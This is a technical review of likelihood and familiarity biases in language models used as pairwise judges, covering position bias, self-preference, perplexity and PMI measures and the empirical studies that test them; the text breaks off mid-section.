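# Response-Likelihood Controls in Pairwise Judging by Language Models

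## Pairwise judging and the two probabilities involved

In pairwise judging, a language model, called the judge, receives a question and two candidate answers and reports which answer is better. Developers adopted this practice, usually called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), because human graders are slow and expensive and because open-ended questions have no answer key that a simple program could check against. Judges tend to favour some answers for reasons unrelated to quality. One suspected reason is that a judge prefers the answer whose text it finds more probable. Testing this requires two different probabilities, which the same model computes and which are easy to confuse.

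*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a prompt that later studies reused. It instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard the order and length of the answers. The question follows, then two answers labeled A and B. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with A, B, or C for a tie. A forced choice removes the tie option, so the judge must choose A or B. With this kind of prompt, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the votes where neither side called a tie, while two human experts agreed with each other on 81%.

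### Where the verdicts go

The most familiar use of pairwise judging is evaluation, where models are ranked by their win rates over thousands of verdicts. A bias that the judges share can therefore distort the ranking, and adding more judges may not remove it. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) ran twelve judges on 2,205 answer pairs in seven languages and compared the verdicts with human annotations. The five best judges agreed with one another more than with the humans (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.46 against 0.28), and their majority vote did no better than the best single judge.

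Verdicts also serve as training feedback. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, asked a model to compare two responses and recorded the probabilities it gave the tokens "1" and "2" as the name of the better one. These probabilities form a soft label, such as 0.6 for the first response and 0.4 for the second. The labels train a reward model, a network that scores answers, and reinforcement learning then trains a chat model to score highly, so the chat model learns to produce whatever the judge favours. Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those of the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% when the labels came from people. The paper estimates that machine labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human labelling. This saving encourages the use of more AI labels, and *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) concentrates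 on the case where they outnumber human ones. It treats the feedback as biased wherever the judge's probability of preferring an answer differs from the human probability.

A third group of studies uses forced choices to find out what a model itself prefers. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offer a model two portfolios and infer its attitude to risk from the letter it produces. For instance, one portfolio might have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% and 20%. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses a forced choice for every possible pair of items in four collections, including jokes and moral dilemmas. The jokes and dilemmas have no answer key, so a bias in the forced-choice method is hard to distinguish from the preference it is supposed to measure.

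### One model, two probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

p(i) = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

Here u_i is the logit of token i, and τ is the temperature, which spreads the probabilities out when high and concentrates them on the top token when low. The system draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats.

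The first probability is the response likelihood of an answer, which is the probability that the model would write that exact answer when given only the question. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each conditional on the question and the preceding tokens. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a likelihood of 0.36. An answer of 200 tokens at 0.8 each has a likelihood of about 4 in 10²⁰, which is why studies work with logarithms and per-token averages.

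The second is the probability that the model assigns to a label, such as the single token "A", as the next token. The prompt is longer here, containing the question, both answers and the instruction to choose, so the model does not have to write either answer. If the judge writes an explanation first, the label probability also depends on that explanation.

The two probabilities are for different tokens after different prompts, and no mathematical identity connects them. A model could assign one answer a likelihood a million times higher than the other and still give the label of the less likely answer a probability of 0.9. Some connection is plausible because the same network weights produce both numbers, but its strength has to be measured experimentally.

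In related work, *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared how likely a model is to produce an answer with how likely it is to endorse that answer in a yes/no question, and found that the two can differ widely. The small open model Gemma-2-2B gave "fruit" as the most probable continuation of "Olives are a kind of", yet answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. It endorsed "mammal" for poodles but gave the word a low probability as a continuation. Across a set of such word pairs, the correlation between the two scores was 0.76. Part of that comes from the model being right in both modes, and among the correct pairs alone the correlation fell to 0.55. On a synonym-substitution task, the figures were 0.58 and 0.33.

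Some of this mismatch is inconsistency, but some of it is exactly what a sensible speaker would show. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both right answers to the same medical question, and the first is far more common. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, and hardly anyone asked for an example says oganesson. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, work out what relation to expect in an idealised agent that never gives an answer it believes wrong when asked for a right one, and never gives one it believes right when asked for a wrong one. Write V for the probability that the agent endorses an answer, G for the probability that it produces the answer when asked for a correct one, and G′ for the probability that it produces the answer when asked for an incorrect one. Then

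V / (1 − V) = (G / G′) × r

where r compares how readily the agent would utter the answer as a wrong one, given that it thinks it wrong, with how readily it would utter it as a right one, given that it thinks it right. If an answer's general frequency affects both cases alike, r is close to 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that helium has G = 0.3 and G′ = 0.003, while oganesson has G = 0.002 and G′ = 0.00002. The odds of endorsement are 100 to 1 for both, although the agent is 150 times likelier to say helium. Raw probability has dropped out of the verdict.

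Rodriguez and colleagues stress that real models are not such agents. A yes/no check of one answer also differs from a comparison of two. Still, the derivation gives reason to doubt that a coherent model must prefer what it is likely to say. If a judge's verdicts do follow response likelihood, the pattern needs an explanation, which could be shared quality, shared habits of phrasing, or a bias.

### The choice score and position bias

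A single letter doesn't show how close the decision was, so many studies read the label probabilities directly. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, divide the probability of one answer's label by the sum of both labels' probabilities, repeat the judgement with the answers in the opposite order, and average the two results. This average is the choice score. The division matters because some probability always falls on other tokens, such as the letter for a tie or the start of an ordinary sentence.

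A judge might see answer 1 under the label A and answer 2 under the label B, and give A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2. The remaining 0.2 goes to other outputs. Answer 1 then scores 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Suppose that when the answers switch labels, the judge gives A a probability of 0.5 and B a probability of 0.3. Answer 1 is now under B, so it scores 0.3 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.375.

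| Order | p(A) | p(B) | Score of answer 1 | Score of answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 first | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Answer 2 first | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Average | | | 0.5625 | 0.4375 |

The judge prefers label A in both orders, whichever answer it labels. This is position bias, a preference for a particular place in the prompt. The first order alone would have shown a clear win for answer 1, and the second alone a modest win for answer 2. Averaging the two orders gives a slight preference for answer 1.

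Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, show why the swap works. Suppose the log-odds in favour of answer 1 consist of a preference plus a position effect, and that the position effect keeps its size and changes its sign when the answers trade places. Half the sum of the two log-odds is then the preference and half the difference is the position effect. In the example the log-odds are ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 1.10 and ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ −0.51. The preference comes to about 0.29 and the position effect to about 0.80, nearly three times as large. With a single order only their sum is visible. (A preference of 0.29 on its own corresponds to a score of 0.573 rather than 0.5625, since averaging probabilities is not quite the same as averaging log-odds.)

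Position bias was severe in the first generation of judges. Zheng and colleagues sampled GPT-3.5 twice per question to get pairs of very similar answers, and found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24%. In one case, on business etiquette in Japan, GPT-4 called the first answer more detailed, then said the same of the other answer after the two were swapped. Later models vary a good deal. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite failed to choose the same answer in both orders 25% of the time, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters 44% and Llama3-8B-Instruct 76%.

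In Mikhailov and colleagues' comparisons, which allowed ties, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 kept between 83% and 87% of their verdicts after the two responses swapped positions, and Qwen2.5-7B kept 31%. Qwen3-32B changed its verdict in about a third of cases despite showing almost no net lean to either position, so a judge with little average position bias can still be unstable on individual pairs.

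How to score an unstable pair is partly a matter of convention. Zheng and colleagues count it as a tie. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of model preferences, treats it as indifference. When asked to choose between 3,000 dollars and a car, for example, GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders, which averaged to 50-50. In support of this reading, *Utility Engineering* reports that averaged choices fit a utility model much better than choices from one order. The judge in the worked example would also have picked "A" in both orders, so both rules would record a draw, while the choice score is 0.5625.

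Forced choices cannot establish whether the indifference is real. Zhang and colleagues prove that any split between A and B is compatible with any share of underlying ties below 100%. A 60-40 split might come from a judge that never sees a tie, or from one that would call a tie 90% of the time and divides the rest 6 to 4. A choice score near one half can therefore mean two equally good answers, two closely matched answers, or a position effect that outweighed everything else.

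### Self-preference

Swapping the order of the answers does not remove a bias that depends on their text. The best-known bias of this kind is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour answers it generated itself. Zheng and colleagues tested for it early on, calling it "self-enhancement bias". GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own 25% more, but GPT-3.5 showed no such tendency and the data were limited. They drew no conclusion, and noted that a controlled test is hard because nobody can easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

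A high win rate for a judge's own answers is not enough to show bias, since a strong model may write better answers. Measuring bias therefore requires a quality baseline, an independent standard such as human votes. Wataoka and colleagues define self-preference as the rate at which the judge picks its own answer when humans also preferred it, minus the rate at which it picks the other answer when humans preferred that one. For GPT-4, the first rate was 0.945 (1,852 of 1,960) and the second was 0.425 (118 of 278), giving a bias of 0.52. A bias of zero would mean that the judge agreed with humans equally often in both situations.

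Self-preference persists in newer models, though not in all of them. Mikhailov and colleagues compared judges with human annotators and control judges. They found self-preference of 5 to 11 percentage points in nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a model from its own family. LLaMA-3.3-70B slightly disfavoured its own answers.

A judge also doesn't need to be told who wrote each answer to favor its own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions without names attached, and every judge placed its own answer higher than outside judges placed that same answer. Revealing the names reduced the bias by about eight percent, so most of the effect must come from something in the text itself.

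Probability is an obvious candidate. A model draws tokens from its own distribution, so its text tends to consist of tokens to which it assigns high probability, while another model's answer comes from a different distribution. Wataoka and colleagues report that models tend to assign their own outputs lower perplexity, a per-token measure that falls as text becomes more probable. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sorted the outputs of twelve models by each judge's perplexity and found that a judge's own outputs rarely fell in the higher-perplexity quarters.

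When a judge picks its own answer, it may favour that answer because it wrote it or because the text is probable. In the second case, it would have picked another model's answer just as readily if that answer had been equally probable. The two explanations predict the same verdict on most pairs. Separating them requires pairs in which the other model's answer is at least as probable to the judge as its own, and ordinary evaluation data contain few of these.

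## Measuring how probable an answer is

Researchers use several measures of an answer's probability, and these can rank the same two answers in opposite orders. They therefore have to choose a measure before they can compare two answers at equal probability.

All of them start from the probabilities of individual tokens. Let x be the question and y an answer of T tokens, y_1 to y_T. The total log-probability is

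L(y) = Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

This is the natural logarithm of the response likelihood. It is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean a more probable answer. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the mean log-probability per token, and perplexity is the exponential of its negative:

M(y) = L(y) / T

PPL(y) = exp(−M(y))

A perplexity of 4 corresponds to an average token probability of one in four (a geometric average). The likelihood gap between two answers y and z is the difference of their means, which is also the difference of their log perplexities with the sign reversed:

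M(y) − M(z) = ln PPL(z) − ln PPL(y)

Suppose one answer has 4 tokens with a log-probability of −1.0 each, and another has 20 tokens at −0.5 each.

| Measure | Short answer | Long answer | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −4 | −10 | Short |
| Mean per token | −1.0 | −0.5 | Long |
| Perplexity | 2.72 | 1.65 | Long |

The judge is about 400 times more likely to write the short answer than the long one, but the likelihood gap favours the long answer by 0.5. If the judge picks the long answer, its choice matches the ranking by perplexity but not the ranking by total probability.

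Wataoka and colleagues sorted answer pairs by their difference in perplexity, without taking logarithms. The same perplexity difference can correspond to different gaps in average log-likelihood per token. A difference of 1.07 is a gap of 0.5 when the perplexities are 1.65 and 2.72, but only 0.055 when they are 18.93 and 20.

### Length and tokenisation

A longer answer nearly always has a lower total log-probability than a shorter one, so a judge that favours long answers would seem to disfavour probable text. This matters less when the answers are single sentences. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues, 2024) uses such answers and takes the plain total as its likelihood score.

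Averaging over tokens removes most of the length penalty, though it is not obvious why it works so well. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) suggests two reasons. The softmax may give slightly too much probability to irrelevant tokens at every step, and this loss adds up over a long text. Tokenisers also tend to produce vocabularies whose tokens are about equally frequent, in which case a text's token count roughly tracks how improbable the text would be without the question.

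One compromise between the total and the mean divides the total by ((5 + T)/6)^0.8. In the example above, it gives −2.89 for the short answer and −3.19 for the long one, so the short answer wins narrowly. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) tried this measure in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*. They asked 100 people which of two eight-word sentences they would be more likely to encounter, and used nine language models to predict the choices. Their main analysis used totals. When they let a regression combine the total, the mean and the compromise, accuracy improved by 0.95% on average and the ranking of the models stayed the same. They suspect the effect was small because their sentences were so similar in length. Answers to chat questions can run from one line to a page, so the choice of measure may matter more there.

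The mean also depends on the tokeniser. One model's vocabulary may contain "beehive" as a single token, while another's splits it into "bee" and "hive". Golan and colleagues point out that this changes how the total divides among the tokens but not what the total measures. The mean, however, changes with the number of tokens, so a text with a total of −10 has a perplexity of 1.65 if the tokeniser splits it into 20 tokens and 1.49 if it splits it into 25. Perplexities from different judges are therefore not directly comparable.

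A single judge uses the same tokeniser for both answers, but long, rare words still cause a milder problem. Once the first pieces of such a word are in place, the remaining pieces are nearly certain, and these easy tokens raise the mean. Golan and colleagues found an extreme case with bidirectional models such as BERT, which predict a missing token from the words on both sides. Using the common shortcut of adding up each token's log-probability given all the others, BERT scored "Khrushchev schizophrenic so far disproportionately goldfish fished alone" at −22.84 and "I found so many in things and called" at −55.14. When Golan and colleagues instead filled in the tokens one after another, the scores were −162.31 and −55.89. All 30 participants chose the second sentence. Chat models predict from left to right, so the first piece of a rare word still gets its low probability, but the later pieces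 are as predictable as before and count equally in the average.

Stock phrases have a similar effect. Suppose "The answer to your question is" precedes the four-token answer, adding six tokens at −0.1 each. The total falls slightly, from −4 to −4.6, but the perplexity drops from 2.72 to 1.58, lower than that of the 20-token answer, even though the content is the same. A judge's own answers probably contain many of its habitual phrases, so part of their low perplexity may come from words that add no content.

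### Competing wordings

Both the total and the mean apply to one exact string, but most ideas can be worded in many ways. The different wordings compete for probability, which Holtzman and colleagues call surface form competition. In their main example, the question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A language model is likely to say "Bathtub", which is not on the list. The probability given to "Bathtub" leaves less for "Whirlpool bath", the correct option, so "Puddle" can end up with the highest probability among the listed options.

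Small differences in wording can greatly change an answer's probability. After "The bar closed because", GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which makes the first about 55 times as probable, although the two explanations are equally good. Holtzman and colleagues then scored "the bar closed" after each of the two times, and both scores were about −12. The scored string was now the same in both cases, so its wording could not favour either option.

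*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives the problem a formal measure. For each listed answer ℓ, let G_ℓ be the set of all strings that express the same idea, including ℓ itself. The amount of competition is

SFC = Σ_ℓ [P(G_ℓ | x) − P(ℓ | x)]

The paper also shows that competition cannot change the model's top choice if the probability on unlisted strings is smaller than the difference in probability between the top two listed answers. For example, if the listed answers have probabilities of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.05, the unlisted strings share the remaining 0.15. Even if all of that belonged to rewordings of the second answer, its total would be only 0.40. This guarantee is useful for one-word answers but not for answers of several hundred words, because nearly all the probability then lies on strings other than the two candidates.

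Holtzman and colleagues propose a correction that subtracts the answer's log-probability without the question. In its general form this is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(x, y) = log P(y | x) − log P(y)

It measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer. In practice, estimates of P(y) with no context at all varied wildly, partly because GPT-2 and GPT-3 had no training in producing isolated fragments. The paper therefore replaces the question with a short neutral stub, such as "because" for the bar example or "? the answer is:" for general questions. The resulting score, domain-conditional PMI, picked the right option more often than the total or the mean on most multiple-choice datasets, but there were clear exceptions. These are the accuracies, in percent, of the largest GPT-3 model on four of the datasets:

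| Dataset | Total | Mean | Domain-conditional PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

In HellaSwag, the task is to choose the best continuation of a passage. The wrong options are machine-written texts that stay on topic but are odd even when read without the passage. Subtracting the probability of the option without the passage discards evidence of that oddness. In ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the right answer is often a stock phrase, so the unadjusted total works well.

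Those experiments were about finding the right answer, whereas a likelihood control has to capture whatever might be biasing the judge. An answer's log-probability given the question is the sum of its log-probability after the neutral stub, which reflects how familiar the wording is in general, and its domain-conditional PMI, which reflects how well it fits this question. Rewarding fit is close to the judge's job, while rewarding familiar wording is the bias that the familiarity account describes. PMI alone would therefore be a poor control, since it removes general familiarity, which is much of what the study is looking for. Entering the two parts separately would be more informative.

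### The text before the answer

Studies also differ in the text they place before the answer, so they measure different quantities under the name "likelihood". An obscure footballer's name, for example, is improbable in a summary by itself but quite probable after an article about him. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, computed perplexity on the text of news summaries. Wataoka and colleagues computed it for chat answers given the user's prompt. Ohi and colleagues computed it for a sentence given both the input data and a description of the task, such as an instruction to describe the data in English.

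A chat model's score for an answer also depends on the chat template, the system prompt and the end-of-reply marker. The chat template is the fixed format used for conversations in training, with special markers where the user's message ends and the reply begins. If a researcher leaves these markers out, the model treats the question as part of an ordinary document, where the next line could as easily be another question as an answer. The system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the conversation. If it tells the model to be brief, a long answer becomes less probable. If the end-of-reply marker is left out, the score for "Canada" is the probability of all replies that begin with "Canada", including page-long ones.

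A researcher could measure an answer's token probabilities inside the judging prompt instead of after the question alone. One argument for this is that the judge processes that prompt before it chooses. But the second answer follows the first, so its probabilities depend on what the first one says. If both quote the same formula, the second copy is much more probable than the first, and the likelihood gap therefore changes with the order of presentation. The answers also appear in the judging prompt as part of a user's message rather than as the model's own reply. A probability from the judging prompt is therefore a different variable from one measured after the question alone, and a study that uses it should at least average over both orders.

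Models that write out their reasoning before replying add another complication. Their probability of giving answer y is a sum over every possible reasoning text r:

P(y | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

Nobody can compute this sum in full. Researchers can sample some reasoning texts and average the answer's probability over them, or they can skip the reasoning and score the answer directly, which measures the model in a mode it may rarely use.

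### Masked perplexity

One recent method tries to separate an answer's content from its style. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked whether judges prefer English answers merely because those answers have low perplexity. Their answers were options from a multiple-choice test, and a model would rarely reply to a question with a bare option. An option can therefore have high perplexity because of its style, even if its content is what the model would have said.

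They first used GPT-5 to discard questions that make no sense without the options, such as "Which of the following is true?" The procedure then has three steps:

1. The judge answers the question without seeing the options, under an instruction to reply concisely and without explanation. This gives a sample of its natural style.
2. GPT-4.1 merges each option into that reply. It produces two versions that should be identical except for the core of the answer, which it encloses in tags.
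3. The researchers remove the tags, run each version through the judge after the question, and compute perplexity over the core tokens only.

The last step uses a mask, a number m_i that is 1 for tokens in the core and 0 for all others:

PPL_mask = exp(−Σ m_i log p(x_i | x_<i) / Σ m_i)

Here x_i is the i-th token of the whole text and x_<i is everything before it. In the earlier example with a stock opening, ordinary perplexity was 1.58. Masking the six opening tokens brings it back to 2.72, the value for the content. The opening still influences the result because the core tokens are conditioned on it, but it is the same for both options and its tokens are no longer included in the average.

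Zhou and colleagues give an example from an ethics question about what it means to call an action intrinsically permissible. The judge's own reply was that the action is morally acceptable in itself, regardless of its consequences. The right option contained the words "apart from its effects", and the wrong one "only because of its effects". GPT-4.1 placed a version of each option between the reply's opening, "the action is", and its ending, "regardless of its consequences".

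GPT-4.1 was instructed to remove anything that gave the answer away, but in this example it left an ending that comes from the judge's own correct answer and contradicts the wrong option. The ending does no harm here, because a left-to-right model computes the probability of the core before it reaches the ending. A similar remnant before the core would make one option more probable than the other. Zhou and colleagues say that they could not check the rewritten answers by hand, and that some mismatch of framing and phrasing remains. Different wordings also still compete for probability, since the judge wrote "morally acceptable in itself" and the mask scores the test's phrase "apart from its effects, morally permissible". The measured text also differs slightly from the original options, which are what the judge compares.

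Random error in a likelihood measure weakens its apparent link with the judge's choices, and researchers may then attribute part of likelihood's effect to something else. Zhou and colleagues conclude that language matters beyond perplexity, but acknowledge that such noise could exaggerate the result. The method is also hard to extend to ordinary chat answers. The core of a test question may be five words, but a page of advice has no small core to mark, and merging the advice into another style would mean rewriting nearly all of it.

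### Closed models and substitute scorers

All these measures require the probability of every token in a given text. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, a researcher can get these probabilities by running the text through the model. With a closed model, the researcher gets only what the company's API returns, which may include probabilities for tokens the model generates but not for text it didn't generate. That is enough to compute a choice score, but not response likelihood.

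Wataoka and colleagues obtained choice scores for GPT-4 but no perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-Turbo, so they left both out of the perplexity analysis. GPT-4 had shown the strongest self-preference of their eight judges, so the analysis lacks the case that most needs explaining. They added Llama 2 and Llama 3 as more capable judges, but the dataset had no human ratings of answers by those models. The addition could therefore test whether the two models favour low perplexity in general, but not whether perplexity explains a preference for their own answers.

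Access to log-probabilities also changes over time. In 2024, Stureborg and colleagues reported that OpenAI did not provide them for its best models. They estimated a judge's average score by sampling ten replies and taking the mean. Sampling works for a rating with few possible values, but it cannot recover the likelihood of a long answer, because that exact text will almost never appear in a sample.

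The usual workaround is to score the text with another model. Ohi and colleagues used likelihoods from Llama2-13B for a GPT-3.5 judge. Stureborg and colleagues used text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judges, to stay as close to the judges as possible.

How far this is justified depends on how well models agree about which text is more probable. On 90 random pairs of sentences from Reddit, Golan and colleagues found that two models ranked the pair the same way 84.5% of the time on average, ranging from 75.6% for GPT-2 and a simple recurrent network to 93.3% for GPT-2 and RoBERTa. But they also found natural sentences on which two models disagreed sharply. GPT-2 gave "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand" a log-probability of −50.72 and "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" −32.26. ELECTRA, another of the nine models, reversed the ranking, giving them −38.54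 and −58.26. These models were small by current standards and the texts were very short, so the exact rates may not carry over to modern judges.

A substitute model is thus a reasonable guide to whether a text is predictable in general. If a judge's ratings rise with the likelihood the substitute assigns, the judge favours text that language models commonly assign high probability, or something that accompanies such text, such as good grammar. Self-preference is harder to study this way, because GPT-4 may assign unusually high probability to an answer it wrote, and a Llama model's likelihoods can fail to reflect this. If a researcher matches two answers by their likelihood under Llama and GPT-4 still prefers its own, the two may not have been equally probable under GPT-4. GPT-4's choices may also follow its own likelihoods even if they show no relation to Llama's.

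## Evidence that judges favour probable answers

Three studies from 2024 established the idea that judges favour probable text. Ohi and colleagues and Stureborg and colleagues had judges rate one text at a time, while Wataoka and colleagues had them choose between two answers. Ratings of single texts are weaker evidence about pairwise judging because the texts respond to different inputs, and an easy input may lead to text that is both more probable and better. The two answers in a pair respond to the same question, so its difficulty is the same for both.

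### Scoring one answer at a time

Ohi and colleagues define likelihood bias as a tendency to rate probable text higher than humans do, and improbable text lower. They rescaled the judge's ratings and the human ratings to the same mean and range, then subtracted one from the other:

U(t) = S_judge(t) − S_human(t)

A positive U means the judge overrated text t. Their BiasScore is Spearman's correlation between U and the log-likelihood of the text. It depends only on rank order and runs from −1 to 1. A score of zero means the judge's overrating neither rises nor falls with likelihood.

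GPT-3.5 and Llama2-13B judged outputs from two tasks. In data-to-text, a system turns database entries into English sentences, and humans had rated 2,846 of these on five criteria. In grammatical error correction, humans had rated 4,221 corrected sentences for grammar and fluency. Each prompt included eight rated examples, which were picked at random for the "before" results in the table and chosen to reduce the bias for the "after" results.

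| BiasScore | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after | Llama2-13B before | Llama2-13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text: relevance | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Data-to-text: data coverage | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Data-to-text: correctness | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Data-to-text: text structure | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Data-to-text: fluency | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Data-to-text: all criteria | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
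| Correction: grammar | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Correction: fluency | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Correction: both | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

With random examples, every correlation was positive. In data-to-text, the correlations were generally weaker for fluency and text structure than for relevance and data coverage. Ohi and colleagues suggest that likelihood does less harm when it is a reasonable sign of what the judge is rating, as it is for fluency. The other task doesn't fit this explanation well, because GPT-3.5 had its highest BiasScore for grammar, which is also a property of the text alone.

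Although the likelihoods for both judges came from Llama2-13B, GPT-3.5's ratings followed them more closely than Llama's own ratings did. If judges favoured text because it was familiar to them in particular, one would expect Llama's ratings to follow them more closely. The result fits better with a preference for text that is predictable to language models in general. Sentence length could also explain part of the result, because the study used total log-likelihoods, which favour short sentences. A judge that rated short sentences higher than humans did would therefore also get a positive BiasScore.

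To reduce the bias, Ohi and colleagues looked for training texts that were high-likelihood and overrated, or low-likelihood and underrated. They put the eight most extreme examples into the prompt with their human ratings. In data-to-text, this nearly eliminated Llama's overall bias, but most of GPT-3.5's remained. Both reductions narrowly missed significance at the 5% level. GPT-3.5's correlation with human ratings rose significantly, from 0.48 to 0.58. In grammatical error correction, no change was significant.

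One test sentence, "The Motor sport of Vision is in Fawkham", ranked 541st in likelihood out of 568. Humans gave it 85 out of 100. Llama gave it 2.46 out of 5 with the random examples and 4.32 with the chosen ones. The improvement doesn't prove that likelihood caused the low rating, because the chosen examples were also cases where the judge and humans disagreed strongly. The judge may just have learned from them how humans use the scale.

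Ohi and colleagues end by suggesting that likelihood bias might explain why judges favour their own answers, since a model may assign high likelihood to text it wrote. This is an early statement of the familiarity account, and they leave it for future work.

Stureborg and colleagues called the effect "familiarity bias", after the psychologist Robert Zajonc's work on people's liking for familiar things. They used SummEval, a dataset with expert ratings of 16 machine-written summaries for each of 100 news articles. They grouped the summaries by the rating that GPT-4 or the experts had given, and computed the average perplexity of each group under text-davinci-003. They then did the same for the articles. For coherence, the averages were as follows (GPT-4 gave no summary a 1):

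| Coherence rating | Summaries, rated by GPT-4 | Summaries, rated by experts | Articles, rated by GPT-4 | Articles, rated by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 8.32 | 7.67 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 7.72 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.51 | 7.63 |

The summaries' perplexity falls as their ratings rise for both GPT-4 and the experts, but much more steeply for GPT-4. The articles' perplexity also falls as GPT-4's ratings rise, but shows no trend with the experts' ratings, even though neither was rating the articles. The two GPT-4 trends may be the same effect, since a summary of an article with unusual names and topics will contain some of them.

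Stureborg and colleagues report no significance tests for this result and no group sizes. Group sizes matter because a harsh rater gives the top rating to only a few excellent summaries, which may have unusually low perplexity. GPT-4 was harsher than the experts on consistency, meaning factual agreement with the article. But a harsh rater also gives low ratings to more middling summaries, which should lower the perplexity of the low-rated groups. GPT-4's groups for consistency had higher perplexity than the experts' groups at rating 2 (7.61 against 7.42) and rating 3 (7.46 against 7.07), so harshness cannot be the whole explanation.

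Both studies used human ratings as the quality baseline. *Rectify Evaluation Preference* (Tian, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead used mathematics problems with known answers. Qwen2-7B, LLaMA3.1-8B and Mistral-7B solved the same problems, and the researchers kept sets of three solutions that reached the same final answer. Half of these answers were right, and each model contributed 630 solutions. All three models then judged every solution individually as correct or wrong.

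The researchers measured leniency as the percentage of wrong solutions a judge accepted minus the percentage of right solutions it rejected. They sorted the solutions into ten groups by perplexity under the judge. For all three judges, leniency fell as perplexity rose (p < 0.05). The measure treats right and wrong solutions separately, so the trend cannot arise merely because right solutions are more probable. However, more probable wrong solutions might contain subtler mistakes, which could also contribute to the trend.

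The results for self-preference were less uniform:

| Leniency of judge (percentage points) | Qwen's solutions | LLaMA's solutions | Mistral's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 66.0 | 34.6 | 2.5 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 16.8 | 17.8 | −30.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 86.7 | 81.3 | 86.0 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that each model tends to be more lenient towards its own solutions, but only Qwen2-7B was clearly more lenient towards its own than towards those of both other models. LLaMA was about equally lenient towards its own solutions and Qwen's. Mistral was very lenient towards all three models' solutions, and most lenient towards Qwen's. A judge can therefore be more lenient towards probable text without clearly favouring its own solutions.

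### Choosing between two answers

Wataoka and colleagues took their pairs from Chatbot Arena, a dataset of 33,000 conversations in which a person compared answers from two models. The eight judges were GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and six small open models, and all eight had written answers in the dataset. Their bias measure comes from research on fair classification, where "equal opportunity" means that a classifier recognises good cases equally often in every group. A hiring program, for example, should accept qualified men and qualified women at the same rate. Here the two groups are the judge's own answers and its opponents' answers, and human votes decide which answers are good.

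The counts behind GPT-4's bias of 0.52 are:

| | GPT-4 chose its own answer | GPT-4 chose the other answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human chose GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 | 1,960 |
| Human chose the other answer | 160 | 118 | 278 |
| Total | 2,012 | 226 | 2,238 |

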